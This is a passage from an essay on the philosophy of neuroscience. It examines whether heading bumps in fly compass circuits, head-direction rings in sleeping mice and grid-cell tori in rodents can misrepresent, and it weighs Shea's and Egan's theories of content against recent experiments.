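In *A neural heading estimate is compared with an internal goal*, Green, Vijayan and colleagues (2019) displaced the bump while tethered flies walked along a steady course. The flies slowed down and turned in the direction that would bring the bump back to where it had been.

Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, repeated the test and followed the signal further towards the legs. They engineered some of the shifting neurons to respond to the chemical ATP, then puffed it onto them. This moved the bump around the ring as if the fly had turned. The fly usually turned right after a clockwise jump and left after an anticlockwise one, which in each case moves the bump back towards where it started. The bump returned to its starting position in 40 per cent of trials.

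During these trials the team also recorded from DNa02, a neuron that sends commands from the brain to the circuits that move the legs. It lies two synapses downstream from the compass neurons. Each side of the brain has one DNa02 neuron, and the fly's turning speed depends on the difference between the two neurons' firing rates. A DNa02 neuron often fired a burst of spikes just before the fly made its corrective turn.

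The fly was on course until the experimenters moved its bump, and the turn it made to compensate took it off course. If its frame and its stored goal had both moved with the bump, it would have had no reason to turn. If the bump had lost its content, the direction of the turn shouldn't have depended on the direction of the jump. The best description of trials like these is therefore that the bump misrepresented the fly's heading and the fly acted on the error. The trials in which the bump didn't return are less clear, because the fly may not have been steering towards a goal or may have adopted a new one.

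Someone with Egan's view could describe the same events as a circuit returning a bump to a stored position. That description is true and explains the turn, but it doesn't explain why the turn takes the fly away from its old course unless one adds how the bump normally lines up with the world. Egan would add this as a fact about covariation, whereas Shea would say it is part of what makes the bump's content false.

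This argument relies on a stored goal, for which there is now direct evidence. *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* reports that a different group of neurons, the FC2 cells, has its own bump, which signals the goal. To distinguish the goal from the heading, the researchers suddenly rotated the virtual scene by 90 degrees, which changed the fly's heading but not the direction it wanted to go.

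Flies can keep a navigational goal through a long period in the dark. Weisman, Mohren and colleagues (2025), in *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks*, kept tethered flies walking in a virtual world for more than a week, with a bright bar as their only landmark. On some nights they switched off the bar for 12 hours. The flies walked in circles until it came back, then set off again in roughly their old direction. For the 29 flies, the directions on the days before and after a dark night differed by 28.6 degrees on average, compared with 23.9 degrees when the bar stayed on all night. Random directions would differ by 90 degrees on average.

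The flies' success is surprising because the offset sometimes changes by itself even during recordings of about half an hour. Weisman and colleagues give three possible explanations. The link between the bar and the compass neurons may last through the night after several days' experience of the bar. The flies may find their direction without relying on that link. Or the offset may shift overnight while downstream circuits compensate. The bump would then be in a new place in the morning, but the fly would still go the right way, which would be a clear example of a frame that moves without any error. The team did not record the compass neurons in these flies, so they can't yet tell which explanation is correct.

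### The ring in sleep

Peyrache, Lacroix and colleagues (2015), in *Internally organized mechanisms of the head direction sense*, recorded groups of head-direction cells in mice that were awake and then asleep. Cells with similar preferred directions continued to fire together during sleep, so there was still a bump, even though the head was still and there was little sensory input. These relations held within the thalamus, within the postsubiculum, and between the two. This is some of the best evidence in mammals that connections inside the brain maintain the ring.

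While the mouse slept, the bump moved away from the direction in which the mouse was lying. In REM sleep, the stage associated with vivid dreams, it moved around the ring about as fast as in a waking mouse. In slow-wave sleep, a non-REM stage, it moved about ten times faster.

REM and non-REM sleep also differ in the shape of the activity. Chaudhuri, Gerçek and colleagues (2019) compared the population activity in each stage with the ring they had found in waking mice. The activity stayed on the same ring in REM sleep, but left it and spread into more dimensions in non-REM sleep. Ajabi and colleagues cite such findings as a reason to look for more than the angle in the activity of waking mice, which led them to network gain.

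A decoder trained on recordings from an awake mouse will give a heading for every moment of REM and non-REM sleep, because it can only output an angle. If the decoded heading is unrelated to the direction the sleeping mouse's head is facing, it will be wrong by 90 degrees on average. In non-REM sleep, the decoder will also assign headings to patterns of activity that never occur when the mouse is awake.

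Senzai and Scanziani (2022), in *A cognitive process occurring during sleep is revealed by rapid eye movements*, recorded head-direction cells in the thalamus of mice while tracking the eyes. During REM sleep, the rapid eye movements matched the changes in decoded heading in both direction and size. When the bump moved as it would for a left turn, the eyes moved left. The researchers concluded that the eye movements were shifts of gaze in a virtual world.

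In a 2024 preprint, *The brain simulates actions and their consequences during REM sleep*, the same two researchers looked for the source of these movements in the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that issues commands to turn. They report that it issues these commands in REM sleep much as it does in waking. The body doesn't turn, but the bump shifts as if it had.

### What a sleeping ring could be wrong about

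A sleeping mouse may have its head to the north while its bump sits at the position for north-east. If the bump still means what it meant when the mouse was awake, the mouse is misrepresenting its heading, and it does so for most of its sleep.

On a covariation-based theory, whether the sleeping bump is in error depends on which occasions count. If the bump's content comes from what it covaries with in normal waking conditions, and it keeps that content whenever it occurs, then the sleeping bump is almost always wrong. If the theory assigns content only while those conditions hold, the sleeping bump has none. Counting waking and sleep together would weaken the correlation with heading without suggesting anything better for the bump to represent. In REM sleep the bump's movements do covary with eye movements, but nobody would conclude that the bump represents eye movements, since that reading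 wouldn't explain the mouse's waking behaviour.

On a use-based theory, the blindfolded rat's bump was wrong because the rat relied on it to find its refuge, but nothing in a sleeping mouse uses the bump to steer. Similarly, a flight simulator's compass may show 45 degrees while the building faces north, but the pilot isn't misinformed because she doesn't use the reading to find out which way the building faces. If the ring has a similar role in REM sleep, its states could represent headings in an imagined journey rather than the mouse's current heading.

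A simulation can still contain errors. If a command in REM sleep calls for a turn of 40 degrees and the bump moves by only 20, the ring has simulated the turn incorrectly, even though the mouse never moved. The match between commands, eye movements and the bump is therefore better evidence for simulation than the existence of a bump in sleep, which a ring driven by noise would also have. But the match doesn't show that the simulation has a function. On Shea's account, the correspondence between bumps and headings gives the ring's activity in sleep a content only if it helps to explain some success that selection or learning has stabilised, such as keeping the connections accurate or rehearsing a route. Without such a benefit, the ring may be active in sleep only because nothing has switched it off.

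The case for simulation is much weaker in non-REM sleep. The bump moves about ten times faster than in waking, and the activity often leaves the ring. Many of the states therefore have no waking counterpart that could give them a meaning, and they more plausibly represent no heading at all. They might still do something useful, such as strengthening memories, without having any content.

To make the use-based question more tractable, researchers could disturb the ring only during REM sleep, leave the mice's total sleep unchanged, and test their homing in the dark the next day. If the mice misjudged their turns, that would suggest that the ring's activity during REM sleep helps keep path integration accurate. Disturbing the ring in a second group during non-REM sleep instead would show whether the benefit depends on activity that stays on the ring.

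## How the fly adds vectors with sinusoidal activity

The best evidence that a bump can be wrong came from experiments in which moving it made flies turn. Those turns depend on neurons that combine the compass signal with other signals. Much of their computation is vector addition, which researchers have now traced nearly all the way from the compass to the legs.

A fly needs to add vectors because its head doesn't always point the way it is going. Wind can blow it sideways, and a walking fly can sidestep or back up. To keep track of where it is, it has to add up its movements as vectors, each with a length and a direction of travel.

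### Waves that add like arrows

Picture eight neurons in a row with preferred directions 45 degrees apart, so that the row covers the full circle. A vector with length A and direction φ can take the form of a sinusoid, the smooth wave that a cosine traces, across the row:

r_j = b + A cos(θ_j − φ)

Here r_j is the firing rate of neuron j, θ_j is its preferred direction, and b is a baseline rate, included because neurons can't fire at negative rates. The phase φ is the position of the wave's peak and gives the vector's direction. The amplitude A is the height of the peak above the baseline and gives the vector's length.

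Now suppose that another row of neurons receives two such waves and adds them, neuron by neuron. Leaving out the baselines,

A cos(θ − α) + B cos(θ − β) = (A cos α + B cos β) cos θ + (A sin α + B sin β) sin θ

= C cos(θ − γ).

The bracketed terms in the first line are the north and east components of the sum of the two vectors. C is therefore the length of that sum and γ is its direction, so adding the two waves gives the wave that represents the sum of the vectors.

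Take a vector of length 3 at 135 degrees and one of length 4 at 45 degrees. Relative to the baseline, the eight neurons have these rates:

| Preferred direction | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° | 225° | 270° | 315° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 at 135° | −2.12 | 0 | 2.12 | 3 | 2.12 | 0 | −2.12 | −3 |
| 4 at 45° | 2.83 | 4 | 2.83 | 0 | −2.83 | −4 | −2.83 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.71 | 4 | 4.95 | 3 | −0.71 | −4 | −4.95 | −3 |

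The two vectors are at right angles, so their sum has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Its direction is 45° + arctan(3/4), or about 82 degrees. The bottom row is exactly the wave that peaks there, even though no neuron prefers that direction.

In 1993, Touretzky, Redish and Wan proposed representing space with sinusoidal arrays of neurons. In *Theoretical principles explain the structure of the insect head direction circuit* (2024), Vilimelis Aceituno, Dall'Osto and Pisokas argue that easy addition can't be the only reason insects use sinusoids, because circuits with other patterns of activity can add vectors in the same way. They suggest that sinusoids also resist noise best.

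Any pattern of activity around a ring is a sum of waves with one, two, three or more peaks. A ring can hold one of these waves only if its connections feed the wave back at full strength, and those connections also feed back noise with the same number of peaks. The variance of the noise therefore grows in proportion to the number of waves the ring holds. The ring with the least noise holds only one wave, which must have a single peak because a wave with two peaks looks the same after a half-turn and so can't distinguish opposite directions.

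This advantage holds only if the connection strengths also follow a sinusoid. Otherwise the connections feed back noise in waves that carry no information about heading. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues found that the wiring of the locust and the fruit fly agreed well with this prediction. However, the results of Kim and colleagues' laser experiments fitted a model of the fly's compass in which excitation reaches only close neighbours, so the evidence on the fly is not entirely consistent.

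### From heading to direction of travel

In *Neural mechanisms of insect navigation* (2016), Webb and Wystrach found only one clear case, the fly's compass, of insect neurons that tracked a navigational variable through more than one kind of cue. *Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation* (Lyu, Abbott and Maimon, 2022) added a second, a bump that follows the fly's direction of travel. The bump is in hΔB cells of the fan-shaped body, a structure near the ellipsoid body.

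Flies flying on a tether saw a bright dot that moved as they steered, like a distant landmark. Below it, a field of dimmer dots streamed past as the ground would if the fly were moving in one of six directions relative to its body. When the dimmer dots simulated forward flight, the hΔB bump lined up with the compass bump. When they simulated flight in another direction, the angle between the two bumps matched the angle between the fly's simulated direction of travel and its heading.

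Four groups of neurons called PFN cells lie between the compass neurons and the hΔB cells. Each group receives a sinusoidal copy of the heading signal in the protocerebral bridge. Each copy grows when the fly moves in one particular direction relative to its body: forward-left, forward-right, backward-left or backward-right.

The copies then shift on their way to the fan-shaped body. The axons of the two forward groups end an eighth of its width to either side, which amounts to 45 degrees. The backward groups' axons shift by the same amount, but they contact the hΔB cells' input branches, which lie half the width of the fan-shaped body away from the output branches. That adds 180 degrees, so these two waves end up 135 degrees to either side of the heading. The hΔB cells sum all four:

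Σ_i L_i cos(θ − H − a_i), with a_i = −45°, 45°, −135° and 135°.

H is the heading, and L_i is the part of the fly's movement that lies along axis i.

Suppose a fly faces east, at 90 degrees, and moves at 4 millimetres per second along its forward-left axis and 3 along its forward-right axis. The forward-left wave has amplitude 4 and peaks at 90 − 45 = 45 degrees, and the forward-right wave has amplitude 3 and peaks at 135. If the backward groups add nothing, the sum is the one in the table, so the fly is travelling at 5 millimetres per second toward 82 degrees, slightly left of where it is facing. If it turned 90 degrees clockwise and kept moving the same way relative to its body, every wave would shift by 90 degrees and the sum would peak at 172.

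In geometry, two axes would be enough because a negative length can represent movement in the opposite direction. According to *Neuronal calcium spikes enable vector inversion in the Drosophila brain*, the fly needs four because these neurons can signal only by becoming more active. Some activity remains in the backward waves when the fly moves forward, but this does little harm because equal amounts of activity in opposite waves cancel.

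Lu, Behbahani and colleagues (2022), in *Transforming representations of movement from body- to world-centric space*, found the same circuit in walking flies. The preferred directions of movement were about 31 degrees to either side of straight ahead for the forward groups and 137 for the backward groups, so the axes are not exactly at right angles. The team also recorded from single cells in the forward groups. In 14 cells, each extra millimetre per second raised the firing rate more when the fly faced the cell's preferred heading. The cells therefore seem to multiply heading and movement signals, as L_i cos(θ − H − a_i) requires, since adding them would produce the same increase at every heading.

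Lyu and colleagues assume that the forward groups act mainly through their synapses on the hΔB cells' output branches. Lu and colleagues instead gave all synapses equal weight in their model, and found that it tracked the direction of travel less well when they weighted synapses on the output branches differently from the others.

### Shortening and lengthening the vectors

If the hΔB cells add four vectors, changing the lengths of some of those vectors should change the sum predictably. Lyu and colleagues tested this in several ways. For technical reasons, they measured the bump not in the hΔB cells but in PFR cells, which receive much of their input from the hΔB cells.

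The researchers lengthened the backward vectors by silencing neurons that probably inhibit the backward groups. The PFR bump moved to about 180 degrees from the compass bump, as if the fly were going backwards. In other flies, they shortened the forward vectors by activating neurons that inhibit the forward groups, and the bump again moved by about 180 degrees on average. Without simulated movement, the PFR bump normally wanders away from the compass bump, but it stayed closer when they suppressed the backward groups.

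The team also blocked the output of the compass neurons in walking flies. A PFR bump still formed, but it no longer tracked the visible landmark. The addition can therefore continue without the compass, but its result then has no fixed relation to the world.

These results fit the model well, but PFR cells have many other inputs, and their bump differs slightly from the hΔB bump. In the three experiments on the forward and backward groups, the team also had to exclude about 70 per cent of the flies because they flew poorly. The measurements show an effect on other neurons, not on where a fly goes.

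To study behaviour, Lu and colleagues put flies one at a time into a dark, ring-shaped channel and used light to activate the flies' sugar-sensing neurons whenever they entered a certain zone. The team stopped the activation after five minutes. Flies that later returned to the zone often searched back and forth around it, although nothing marked the spot. When the team suppressed the forward PFN cells in other flies, those flies also searched, but often in the wrong place, as one would expect if they had added up their movements wrongly. The team did not record the travel bump in the same flies, so we can't compare the error in a fly's bump with how far from the zone it searched.

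To find its way back, a fly would also have to sum the travel vector over time and store the result. If it travelled at 82 degrees for ten seconds at 5 millimetres per second, the stored vector would be 50 millimetres long, and the way back would be at 262 degrees. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* distinguishes between models that store the way home as separate components and models that store it as a single vector. Neither Lyu's team nor Lu's identified the neurons that store it.

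### Comparing a heading with a goal

Steering relies on the same kind of addition. The FC2 cells hold a wave whose peak marks the goal. Neurons called PFL3 cells receive this wave in the fan-shaped body and the heading wave in the protocerebral bridge. *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* gives the firing rate of one PFL3 cell as

f(cos(H − H_pref) + d cos(G − G_pref)),

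where G is the goal direction, H_pref and G_pref are the heading and goal that the cell prefers, and d is the strength of the goal input relative to the heading input. The function f turns the total input into a firing rate, and it rises more and more steeply as the input grows.

One group of PFL3 cells promotes left turns and the other promotes right turns. In *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024) report that the two groups receive the heading wave shifted by 67.5 degrees in opposite directions. PFL2 cells, a related type, receive it shifted by 180 degrees. All three groups add the same goal wave to their shifted heading wave.

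If the heading and goal waves both have length 1 and their peaks are an angle D apart, their sum has length 2 cos(D/2). For a goal at 60 degrees, the lengths are:

| Heading | Left-turn PFL3 | Right-turn PFL3 | PFL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1.32 | 1.89 | 0.52 |
| 60° (goal) | 1.66 | 1.66 | 0 |
| 90° | 1.89 | 1.32 | 0.52 |
| 240° (opposite) | 1.11 | 1.11 | 2 |

At 90 degrees, the fly is facing 30 degrees to the right of its goal. The left-turn group has the longer vector, so the fly turns left until the two vectors are equally long. This depends on f being steeper at higher inputs, which makes a taller wave produce more spikes in total. If f were linear, the peak and trough of each wave would cancel, and a group's total output would be the same however long its vector was.

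The PFL3 groups are also equally active when the fly faces directly away from its goal, so with these cells alone it could get stuck facing that way. But when Westeinde and colleagues rotated the virtual scene by 180 degrees, flies turned at least as fast as they did after a 90-degree rotation. PFL2 cells probably explain this. They are most active when the fly faces away from its goal, and they excite steering neurons on both sides, which amplifies any small difference between left and right. Near the goal they are quiet, so small corrections stay slow and the fly is less likely to overshoot.

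Researchers have manipulated most parts of this circuit. *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* reports that flies settled on one of two headings when a laser activated FC2 cells at either of two places about half the width of the fan-shaped body apart. The headings differed by 166 degrees on average, compared with about 180 expected from the anatomy. Activating the same place produced different headings relative to the landmark in different flies, as expected if the goal uses the compass's arbitrary offset.

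Activating PFL3 cells on one side of the brain made flies turn towards that side in 92 per cent of trials. Activating PFL1 cells, which are similar but have different connections, had no such effect. When Westeinde and colleagues activated PFL2 cells, the flies turned in an unpredictable direction and, if they had been walking forward, stepped back.

The researchers who ran the FC2 experiment also tested flies in which they had blocked the output of some PFL3 cells. They blew air on each fly from a fixed direction for 30 seconds, and the fly turned into it. Then they stopped the air and rotated the scene by 180 degrees. Control flies typically turned back to the direction the wind had come from, and some did so for all six directions tested. Flies with blocked PFL3 cells made larger errors and remembered fewer directions, although the difference was much clearer in one run of the experiment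 than in the other.

PFL3 cells connect directly to DNa02, the steering neuron that fired before flies corrected a displaced bump. Rayshubskiy and colleagues found that DNa02 also receives steering signals driven by smell and temperature, so a fly can turn for reasons unrelated to its compass.

### Does the fly use the correspondence?

The steering circuit meets Shea's condition that later processing respond to a relation between internal states, a condition that the neurons moving the compass bump did not clearly meet. The difference in activity between the two PFL3 groups depends on the angle between the heading wave and the goal wave, and moving either wave makes the fly turn. That angle corresponds to the angle between the fly's heading and its goal direction, and this correspondence helps explain why the fly stays on course.

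Amplitude matters as well as phase in the travel circuit. Shortening the forward vectors reversed the bump in downstream cells, even though the compass could still supply the heading.

The steering circuit also weakens Facchin's objection that a ring's bumps can't be parts of a single structure because only one exists at a time. The heading and goal waves exist in the fly's brain at the same time, and the PFL3 cells respond to the angle between them. Facchin could answer that two waves make a very small structure compared with a map, but the structure is in the fly's brain and not just in a scientist's summary of states that occur at different times.

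Addition also narrows what the activity could represent. Hours and months match the heading ring in their order, but there is no natural way to add an amount of March to an amount of May and get an amount of something in between. Colours fit better, because hue can serve as the angle and saturation as the length, and mixing coloured lights is roughly like adding vectors. Ruling out colours therefore takes Shea's demand for an explanation as well as structure.

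It is less clear what the length of the travel vector represents. Lyu and colleagues found that the wave's amplitude grew with speed mainly when the fly was moving roughly forwards. The hΔB cells may represent speed but get it wrong whenever the fly moves sideways or backwards, or they may represent only the direction of travel. Lyu and colleagues also mention that the signal might be corrected before it reaches the cells that sum it over time. If so, the same amplitude would stand for different speeds in different directions, and there would be no error. To choose between these readings, we need to know what the later cells do.

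We can't tell what these cells do from the wiring alone. *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* describes several models that have essentially the same cells and connections but assign them different functions. In its own simulations, speed is constant and the PFN cells only provide shifted copies of the heading. It took recordings during sideways and backward movement to show that real PFN cells also carry information about the direction of movement.

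### Is "vector addition" explanation enough?

Egan could answer the argument from use by saying that the fly succeeds because its circuit adds vectors, and because the circuit's inputs and output normally covary with the fly's heading, movement and direction of travel. The statement that the hΔB cells represent travel at 82 degrees would then be only a gloss.

One could object that "vector addition" already attributes content. The hΔB cells physically sum their synaptic inputs, and this counts as adding vectors only if phase stands for an angle and amplitude for a length. Egan can accept this, because the angles and lengths in her theory are mathematical, and a mathematical vector need not be the movement of anything.

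The flies that searched in the wrong place are a harder case for Egan. Suppose that suppressing the forward PFN cells distorted only the inputs to the addition, so that the circuit still added correctly but its result no longer matched the fly's travel. To explain why the fly then missed the spot, Egan needs to say that the search relies on the result as a guide to where the fly has been. Shea would say that this reliance helps give the result a content that can be false, while Egan could count it as one more causal fact. They would then agree about how the circuit works and why the fly got lost, but disagree over whether those facts amount to representation.

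## How grid cells encode position on a torus

Nobody has yet identified the neurons that sum a fly's travel vectors and store the total, but in mammals the leading candidates for this function are grid cells. Each point on a ring of head-direction cells can represent a single heading, because headings repeat after 360 degrees. Grid cells, however, go through the same firing rates again and again as a rat keeps walking east, even though the rat never returns to where it started.

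### From a lattice to a doughnut

A grid module is a group of grid cells that share lattice spacing and orientation and differ only in phase. Take a module with a spacing of 50 cm. From one corner of the lattice, let u be the step to the next corner due east, and v the step to the corner 60 degrees anticlockwise of that. In centimetres east and north, u is (50, 0) and v is (25, 43.3). Every point on the floor is some number of steps along u plus some number along v:

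position = a u + b v

A point 100 cm east and 65 cm north of the corner has a = 1.25 and b = 1.5. If the rat moves one whole step along u or v, every cell in the module fires as before. The module's activity therefore depends only on the fractional parts of a and b, 0.25 and 0.5, which correspond to phases of 90 and 180 degrees.

Each phase returns to its starting value after a full step, so each one traces a circle. A surface with two independent circular coordinates is a torus, the shape of a doughnut's surface. We can make one from a single tile of the floor, a rhombus with sides u and v. The firing rates along its left and right edges match, so we can join those edges to make a tube. The ends of the tube also match, and joining them makes a torus. As a rat walks east, the cells' activity goes round the torus once every 50 cm. In 2022, Gardner and colleagues found such a torus in recordings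 from rats.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Principle of Isomorphism*, argue that path integration requires a torus. A metre north followed by a metre east leads to the same place as a metre east followed by a metre north, so the order of two movements shouldn't affect the module's final state. The surface must be finite because firing rates have an upper limit, and it can't have an edge because an edge would interrupt the updating. The torus is the only two-dimensional surface that meets all these conditions. A sphere fails the first because two quarter-turns about different axes give a different result when their order is reversed.

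They reach the same answer from a second starting point, the need to preserve distances on a flat floor. For any closed surface,

∫ K dA = 2πχ,

where K is the curvature at each point and χ is a number that depends only on the type of surface. A flat surface has K = 0 everywhere, so χ must be zero. This leaves only the torus and the Klein bottle, and the Klein bottle is unsuitable because left and right can swap places on it.

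Neither argument explains why the lattice is triangular, because a square lattice also gives a torus. When Xu and colleagues forced a model network's activity onto a torus, its cells formed triangular lattices only if the torus was intermediate in size. On a small torus the firing became diffuse, and on a large one the lattices looked square.

### Sliding a pattern of bumps

Fuhs and Touretzky (2006), in *A Spin Glass Model of Path Integration in Rat Medial Entorhinal Cortex*, extended the attractor idea from a ring to a sheet. They arranged 2,861 model neurons in a disc and set the strength of each connection by the distance between the two neurons. Competition between neurons leaves one bump of activity on a ring, but on the sheet it leaves many, spaced in triangles like coins packed tightly on a table.

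The model moves the bumps by giving each neuron a preferred direction of travel and having it inhibit neurons slightly to one side of itself. When the rat walks east, the neurons that prefer east receive more input and suppress one side of every bump, so the whole pattern slides toward the opposite side. Any given neuron fires each time a bump passes over it. The triangular pattern of activity across the sheet at one moment therefore produces a triangular pattern of places on the floor where a single neuron fires over a long walk.

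Burak and Fiete had found that this network summed velocity poorly, partly because the pattern also rotated. In *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells* (2009), they avoided the problem by connecting the opposite edges of a square sheet of about 16,000 neurons, so that a bump leaving on one side returns on the other. When they fed the network the velocity of a real rat that ran about 260 metres in 20 minutes, the network's estimate of position accumulated less than 15 cm of error, with a lattice spacing of about 48 cm. A sheet with unconnected edges could do as well, but only after careful tuning. In one badly tuned version, the pattern stuck in place whenever the rat moved slower than about 10 cm per second.

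That simulation had no noise. When the neurons fired at random moments, the pattern drifted even without any movement, as a bump does on a ring. A network of 10,000 neurons took about 400 seconds to drift half a lattice spacing, which makes a cell fire midway between its usual places. The time is proportional to the number of neurons, so 2,500 neurons would take about 100 seconds to drift that far.

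The model requires specific connections, and there is some evidence of them in rats. Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, recorded hundreds of cells at once and looked for pairs in which one cell reliably fired just before the other, which suggests a direct connection. Some grid cells have a preferred direction, like the neurons in the model. In 85 pairs, one of these directional cells appeared to excite an ordinary grid cell in the same module. The second cell's lattice was displaced from the first's by about a quarter of the grid spacing on average. The displacement tended to point in the first cell's preferred direction, as the model requires, though individual pairs varied widely. This evidence is weaker than that from the fly, where researchers have traced the synapses.

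### Combining modules

A single module can't distinguish places that are a whole lattice step apart. On a straight line, a module with a period of 40 cm encodes only its phase, the remainder after dividing the position by 40 cm. At 130 cm its phase is 10 cm, while a second module with a period of 56 cm has a phase of 18 cm.

| Period | Phase at 130 cm | All positions below 280 cm with that phase |
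|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 10 | 10, 50, 90, 130, 170, 210, 250 |
| 56 cm | 18 | 18, 74, 130, 186, 242 |

Only 130 appears in both lists. The same pair of phases next occurs 280 cm farther on, at 410 cm, because 280 is the smallest number divisible by both 40 and 56.

Fiete, Burak and Brookings (2008), in *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location*, showed that the range grows quickly with more modules. Periods of 13, 15, 16, 17 and 19 give every whole number from 0 to 1,007,759 a unique set of remainders. Real positions aren't whole numbers, and neurons don't encode phases exactly, but Fiete and colleagues calculated that the range should still be far longer than any one period. It could cover the 100 metres to a kilometre over which wild rats forage.

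Updating is also simple, because neither module needs information from the other. If the rat walks another 30 cm, each module adds 30 to its phase and drops any whole period. The phases become 0 and 48, which are correct for 160 cm. In decimal notation, by contrast, a change in one digit can carry into the next, so adding 1 to 199 changes all three digits.

The disadvantage is that a small error in one module can cause a large error in the decoded position. If the first module slips forward by 8 cm, both phases are 18 cm, which is the correct pair for a position of 18 cm. A decoder that used both phases without correction would be wrong by 112 cm. If both modules slipped forward by 8 cm, the phases would be 18 and 26 cm, and the decoder would give 138 cm, only 8 cm off. The modules therefore need to drift together, or something has to correct them. Fiete and colleagues suggest that the code's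 spare capacity could help with the correction.

Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian (2015), in *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells*, propose instead that the modules form a hierarchy. The module with the largest period locates the animal roughly, and those with smaller periods refine the estimate, so the code covers a distance of only one period of the largest module. The theory predicts that each period is 1.4 to 1.7 times the next smaller one, and Wei and colleagues say that it explains the structure measured in rodents. If they are right, the two modules in the example would cover 56 cm instead of 280 cm.

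### What one module's activity represents

Suppose the rat is at 130 cm and we know only that the first module's phase is 10. The module has the same phase at 90 cm, so its activity can't mean "the rat is at 130 cm".

A phase of 10 might instead mean "the rat is at 10, 50, 90 or 130 cm, and so on". This resembles the disjunction problem but allows for error, since a phase of 10 would be false if the rat were at 100 cm.

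The module might also represent displacement. If its phase changes from 10 to 25 cm, the rat has moved 15 cm, wherever it began. A movement of 55 cm would produce the same change, but the rat couldn't move that far in a fraction of a second. Representing displacement takes a pair of states, however, so something has to store the earlier phase for comparison, as the fly stores a goal.

A single module may be better compared to a digit. The 3 in 130 contributes to what the whole numeral represents, but doesn't by itself represent 130 or the list of all numbers with a 3 in that place. In the same way, the content "130 cm" could belong to all the modules together. *From A to Z* (2012) similarly argues that the grid system gives the best available estimate of the animal's own location and that combining cells with different scales reduces ambiguity.

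On Shea's theory, what a grid module represents depends on how later neurons use its activity. If cells in the hippocampus respond to particular combinations of phases across modules, each module works like one digit in a code for position. A single module can also supply a displacement, if some circuit subtracts a stored phase from the current one and the animal uses the difference to set its course. The same grid cells could be used in both ways.

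### Is the lattice a ruler?

Many neuroscientists regard grid cells as part of the brain's metric for space because the lattice is so regular. On this view, equal changes in phase correspond to equal distances. But the lattice isn't always regular. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which the walls of an enclosure deformed or sheared the lattice. Burak and Fiete discuss others in which researchers changed the length of a familiar box and the lattice stretched or shrank with it, at least for a time.

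Suppose a box is shortened and the grid spacing along its length falls from 50 to 40 cm. The module now completes a full cycle when the rat walks 40 cm instead of 50. It may now represent the distance as a quarter longer than it is, or its unit of length may have changed. The same problem arose with the ring's offset, and a similar test could help. If the rat stored a distance before the change and stopped a fifth short of it afterwards, that would suggest the module was misrepresenting distance.

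A stretched lattice is compatible with the attractor model. Burak and Fiete explain it by a change in the velocity signal. If the signal for eastward movement becomes stronger, the pattern slides further for each step east, and the places where each cell fires are closer together. The pattern of bumps keeps its shape, so the phase differences between cells should stay the same. Yoon and colleagues reported in 2013 that they did. The torus can therefore remain intact in the brain while its mapping to the floor is distorted.

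In a 2023 review, Ginosar and colleagues argued that grid cells don't provide a global metric, because the lattice looks regular in empty boxes but distorts or breaks up in complex and three-dimensional surroundings. They suggested that grid cells might measure only nearby space, or space as it matters for the animal's actions, or that the distortions might mark important places.

Irregularities in the lattice are a bigger problem for reading long displacements off it than for reading places. A distorted lattice can still identify a place, because a neuron that has learned which phases occur at the refuge doesn't need the spacing to be equal everywhere. Working out the distance between two remote places from their phases requires equal spacing, or some way to correct for the distortion.

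Mice seem to need normal grid firing for path integration. In 2018, Gil and colleagues removed NMDA receptors from the entorhinal cortex and neighbouring areas of mice. This disrupted grid cell firing but left other spatial cells there largely unaffected, and the mice became worse at path integration. This evidence is more specific than that from rats with entorhinal damage. However, other neurons in these areas also lost the receptors, so the deletion may have impaired homing in other ways.

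Grid cells can also change their frame of reference during a single journey. In the 2025 study in which mice searched for a lever in the dark, the lattice shifted sideways during the task and became anchored to the lever. The same phase therefore corresponded to different places in the room before and after the shift. Because the cells still tracked the mouse's movements, it is more plausible that they switched from one frame to representing position relative to the lever than that every phase after the shift was an error. Neurons that read the grid cells' output would need some sign of which frame was in use.

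### Sweeps to the left and right

Even when the reference frame is steady, grid cells don't always indicate where the animal is. While a rat runs, activity in its entorhinal cortex and hippocampus rises and falls eight to ten times a second, a pattern called the theta rhythm. Vollan and colleagues studied activity within these cycles by recording from 16 rats foraging in a box 1.5 metres square and decoding a position every 10 milliseconds.

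In a typical cycle, the decoded position began at the rat and swept outwards in a straight line, covering 22.5 cm on average. The sweep pointed about 24 degrees to one side of the rat's head, and the next one usually pointed to the other side. Eighty per cent of sets of three successive sweeps alternated this way, compared with 61 per cent after the researchers shuffled the directions. Sweeps were longer in modules with wider spacing, covering about a fifth of the spacing in each module, so they travelled about the same fraction of the way round each module's torus.

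Cells in a neighbouring area called the parasubiculum flickered left and right in step with the sweeps. Classical head-direction cells kept following the head.

If grid-cell activity always meant "I am here", the rat would be wrong about its position several times a second, always in the same way, yet still run about normally. This counts heavily against that reading. The content could instead depend on timing within the theta cycle. Early activity might mean "I am here", and later activity "that place is ahead on the left". Downstream neurons could tell the two apart because the theta rhythm also reaches them. Alternatively, they might respond only to the average over a whole cycle, in which case the sweep would have no separate content for them.

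Some sweeps reached places where the rat had never been, such as the empty space beside a raised track or the floor beyond a high wall. Covariation can't easily explain this content, because the activity has never occurred while the rat was in those places. Structure explains it better, because the pattern on the torus moves continuously outwards from the rat's present position, so the end of the sweep corresponds to a point at a particular distance and direction from the rat. A single module's final state also fits points a lattice step further on, and only the path of the sweep identifies the nearest one. Vollan and colleagues' interpretation is more convincing because they also found matching sweeps beyond the walls in hippocampal place cells, whose firing doesn't repeat in a lattice.

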